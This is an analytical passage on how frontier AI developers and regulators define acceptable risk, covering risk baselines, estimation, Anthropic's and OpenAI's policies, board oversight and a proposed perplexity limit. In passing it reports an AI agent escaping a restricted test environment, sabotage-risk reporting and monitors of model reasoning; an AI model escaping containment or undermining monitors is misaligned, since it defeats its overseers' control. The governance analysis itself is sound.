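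A threshold for added risk can fail to limit total risk if the baseline changes with each release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers have compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose the invented developer compares each model with the one before, and each adds exactly 0.001. After ten releases the yearly risk has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, but the developer has never exceeded its threshold. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, although a world without recent AI becomes harder to imagine each year. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

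### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable. AI risks are hard to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The necessary information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. In the invented example, one careful analyst could put the risk at less than half the threshold and another at eight times the threshold.

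This is a good argument against a strict rule, but a weaker one against making the estimate. The calculation shows that the developer should find out what successful attacks cost, perhaps from insurers. Until then, it could act on the highest estimate and require safeguards that remove seven-eighths of the rise in the success rate. If the true share of costly attacks turned out to be 1%, the developer would have restricted a useful model unnecessarily.

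Researchers have begun to make such estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models that resemble the invented one. Each combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine security experts estimated how these factors would change if an AI system could complete particular hacking tasks, then discussed their answers and estimated again. Because consulting experts this way takes weeks or months, the researchers also had a language model answer as five experts with different backgrounds, and used its answers for the other eight models. A computer simulation then turned the estimated ranges into a spread of possible yearly losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*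 (2025) sets out the general procedure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with little or no AI. They were lower in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers to help experts see where they disagree. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and if that pattern holds, the invented developer should doubt its estimate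 of 20 attempts more than its 1.2% success rate.

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which link the factors in a risk model so that new evidence about one updates the estimates for the others. They applied them to phishing but did not propose a threshold. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) addresses how to convert capability tests into risk assessments for biological attacks, which is harder because so few such attacks have happened.

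### The pressure to estimate low

A threshold set in advance stops a company from looking at its test results and then declaring the risk acceptable. But it also rewards staff for finding less risk. JPMorgan faced this temptation when it was over its limit, and its new risk model halved the estimate. If the invented developer's staff argue that only 2.5% of successful attacks cost over $1bn, the AI model passes without any safeguards, and nobody can prove them wrong. The survey respondents took this danger seriously, giving the statement that companies may downplay risks an average score of 1.44.

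Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and have different people estimate different steps. For a biological weapon, separate assessors might estimate an attacker's chances of conceiving, acquiring, multiplying, preparing and releasing it. This would make it hard for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate. But small biases compound, so if five assessors each estimate the probability of their step a fifth too low, the combined probability will be only about a third of what it should be. The assessors therefore need to be independent of the developer as well as of one another.

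### Which harms count, and who decides

AI models, like electricity, have countless uses, and critics argue that developers cannot foresee or be responsible for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues accept this but reply that the law already deals with the problem, since courts do not hold people liable for everything they help to cause. A threshold can likewise specify which effects it covers. It might include attacks that users carry out with a model's help and exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces. The proposal best suits risks where a single event causes great harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. It is much less suited to discrimination or the erosion of public trust.

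The time period and the risk categories need careful definition. A one-year period suits business planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A developer could also weaken its threshold by dividing a risk into smaller categories. If it allowed cyberattacks an added 1 in 1,000 chance, then split them into ten types and applied the same limit to each, it would permit about ten times the original risk. American rocket launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total roughly the same.

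Even with a clear scope, people will disagree about what a life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when there is little evidence. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* says participants in discussions at the 2025 summit warned that a precise number can hide those judgements. Koessler and colleagues argue, however, that developers already make these judgements whenever they release a model.

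That is a convincing reason for a company to disclose its level of acceptable risk, but it does not entitle the company to set that level for everyone else. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. would both prefer regulators to set it. The surveyed experts firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

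### Are aviation and nuclear power good models?

At the same summit, people from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and researchers. Some participants doubted that thresholds for AI could be as precise as the ones used in nuclear power and aviation, because AI systems keep changing, serve many purposes and have a short record of incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

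The reply deals with novelty better than with constant change. A nuclear reactor runs for decades, so its operators can collect data on the same equipment, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. The method of stating a level and tracing the steps to harm can still apply, but a figure such as one failure in a billion flight hours is much harder to transfer. Schuett and colleagues found moderate support for basing AI thresholds on those of other industries (0.61), but also agreement that such thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82). Campos and colleagues offer a workable compromise in which developers may depart from other industries' norms but must justify any large departure, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

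## What AI companies and laws now say about acceptable risk

Three main sets of rules apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. None specifies how likely a catastrophe has to be before a developer must stop. The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the European Union's code of practice leave each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, while California's law requires companies to publish a policy and follow it.

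### Seoul, Brussels and Sacramento

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks. According to the UK government, these would set out when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that threshold. This comes close to asking for a risk appetite, but companies could define their thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of by the likelihood of harm, and nobody had the power to enforce the promise. When the summit closed, the UK government announced that 27 countries had also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. More than two years later, OpenAI's head of global affairs was still asking governments for "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping development, and he conceded that AI companies largely set their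 own rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to the public. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out one way to comply. Under its Commitment 4, a company specifies criteria for accepting risk and uses them to decide whether to proceed with a model. For the main risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, and the company must explain why its use of the tiers keeps each risk, and all of them together, acceptable. The criteria may also include estimates of risk but don't have to, so a company can justify the level of risk it accepts without putting a number on it.

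Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. But the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could reject a company's reasons for calling a risk acceptable, though the Code gives no figure for it to cite.

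California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk by its severity, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage to property. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't set a minimum probability. Large developers have to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1m for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each kept their older safety policies and published a separate document to meet their legal obligations.

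### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's legal document is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage in a single incident. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and losing control of a model. It is still working out how to assess manipulation of the public. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures. The framework does not state what probability of harm is acceptable.

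OpenAI instead sorts models into three tiers of capability. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Test scores suggest which tier a model belongs to, and staff then make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as the least a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

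Suppose, however, that two of the company's experts agree on a model's tier and safeguards, but one thinks the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is now 1 in 1,000 and the other thinks it is 1 in 100,000. They could not determine from the published policy whether either figure is too high.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its older voluntary policy, a model's capability tier determines when it needs safeguards. A model with "High" capability needs them before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a model called Astra was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. This classification triggered stronger safeguards. The policy requires such safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which again leaves the company to decide what is sufficient.

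Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any major training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced these documents by November. It wants them to develop into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is normally an argument that a system meets a stated safety target, so this work may eventually lead OpenAI to state one.

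### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It did not define those levels, but the wording implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not meet them. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

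*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sets out the company's two main arguments. The first is that the risk of catastrophe depends on every developer. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second is that the old policy rewarded the company for finding that its models were not dangerous, because crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

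Anthropic's record supports the second argument. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

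The sequence resembles how JPMorgan replaced its risk model while the bank was over its limit. Unlike JPMorgan, Anthropic made the change publicly, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although its policy did not strictly require one. In a smaller case in 2024, the company ran a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months. It explained that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible. Still, in both cases the company relaxed a rule that it had broken or was finding hard to apply.

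Under version 3, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. It could conclude in a report that the risk is unacceptably high and still continue. In banking terms, Anthropic now promises to disclose its risk profile but does not promise to keep it within a risk appetite.

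Williams and Freund at first disliked the update, particularly the loss of the implied promise to pause. They thought this loss made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds partly because they had never expected the company to pause. The old promise also had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", but the second version of the policy let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it better for the company to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise it would not keep.

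That argument is good if Anthropic was never going to pause, which outsiders can't know. The embarrassment of breaking a promise can still restrain a company, and Williams and Freund agree that an admission in a Risk Report will attract less attention than a broken pledge. They also worry that other companies will follow Anthropic's retreat without publishing similar reports, and that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework".

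Anthropic then made three smaller updates by the end of May 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not establish when it will pause.

### Other companies and outside ratings

Capability thresholds are the norm at other companies too. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a clause-by-clause comparison, the evaluation group METR found them in nine companies' policies, including Google DeepMind's and xAI's. METR noted that xAI and a smaller company, Magic, relied unusually heavily on numerical test scores. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and does not specify an acceptable probability of harm for them.

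xAI did publish numbers. Its August 2025 framework accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, for example about making weapons, and lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. These look like levels of acceptable risk, but they measure the model's behaviour. A 5% answer rate could be harmless if the answers are useless to a criminal, or disastrous if a determined user simply asks 20 times. Campos and colleagues would instead have a company derive the answer rate from the harm it accepts.

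Campos's organisation, the non-profit SaferAI, also produced the 2025 study in which one developer scored 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The study rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Those scores predate Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so they don't show whether either change was an improvement. A newer assessment suggests that the main gap remains. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk and to restore its commitment to pausing.

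### What the boards decide

The Financial Stability Board wants a bank's directors to approve the accepted level of risk and to be told about serious breaches. Directors at AI companies have no such figure to approve, so their influence depends on which decisions are brought to them.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and OpenAI (2025) has said that the committee can delay a release. Major changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* also go to the committee "for oversight", while the legal department runs the process. This arrangement resembles the one at banks whose boards only "noted" the risk appetite statement. The power to delay a release is stronger than that, but without a stated risk limit the committee must decide when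 to use it.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and elects most of its directors. The rule covers the right argument, because a company can excuse a great deal by pointing to a reckless competitor. But it doesn't apply if executives conclude that the overall risk is low, and the banks' disasters involved that kind of conclusion. Williams and Freund suggest a better rule, under which the board would have to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability.

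Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. This gives it some of the independence that a bank's internal auditors are meant to have.

### Can one company keep to a limit that its rivals ignore?

Banks also face this pressure. Credit Suisse, for example, cut the margin it demanded from Archegos after hearing that a competitor charged less. But a bank that keeps its standards while rivals lower theirs avoids the loss when the client defaults. An AI developer that holds back a dangerous model doesn't get a similar benefit, because its customers can go to a rival and the public is still exposed to the rival's model.

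Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes an exception for this. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 policy that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this drew criticism. The problem is that every developer can make the same argument about the others. The argument also depends on the company being right that it is more responsible than its rivals, and most companies presumably believe that about themselves.

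OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 showed that one company can stop, at least briefly. It paused some of its work in August while its rivals carried on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. The company later said this second pause came "at a real competitive cost". Both pauses were short and followed problems with OpenAI's own systems, so they are weak evidence that a company could hold back for a year while others overtook it.

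Competition is therefore a serious objection to an unconditional promise to stop, but a much weaker one to stating a limit. A developer could publish the level of risk it considers acceptable. If it exceeded that level, it could say so and name the rival model that it thinks justifies doing so. Banks similarly report serious breaches to people who can object. Anthropic's Risk Reports would come close to this if the company also stated the level it was measuring itself against.

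Rules that bind everyone would remove more of the pressure. Williams and Freund point out that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

### The choice of baseline

Competition also affects how developers measure marginal risk. The hypothetical developer in the previous section has a model that, without safeguards, adds twice the cyberattack risk its limit allows. Suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards. Criminals gain nothing from a second such model, so the developer's model adds no risk compared with today's world and meets the limit. Once both models are available, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, even though the two together add twice the risk the limit allows.

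A fixed baseline would catch this too, but companies do not use one consistently. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. For its lowest tier of cyber risk, it compares the model with publicly available resources, which improve whenever someone releases a better free model. Its 2025 exception for rivals used a third baseline, its competitors' safeguards.

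A company should report risk against both a 2021 baseline, which shows how much AI has changed the danger, and a current baseline, which shows what difference a single release would make. Anthropic now commits to assessing both overall and marginal risk in its Risk Reports.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit for all leading developers. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing it on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity is

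−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" as their log-perplexity falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

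Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with log probabilities that add up to −24. If one company splits the passage into 24 tokens and the other into 30, their models score 1.0 and 0.8, and the second appears more capable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that this would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Developers could correct for the difference by testing on the same text and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

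A harder problem is that perplexity measures general ability, so it indicates risk even less directly than a threshold for hacking or weapons capabilities does. Two models with the same score could have very different safeguards. Later training can also make a model more useful to an attacker without improving its predictions. Pachocki allows for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and judging risk would probably depend heavily on these.

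Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

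In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if his complaint is that the limits can move, since a bank's board may also raise its risk appetite when the bank has more capital. But the bank's regulator sets the minimum capital and can check how much the bank holds. Under OpenAI's proposal, somebody would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards justified a higher limit, and developers who want to exceed the current limit would have an obvious interest in the answer.
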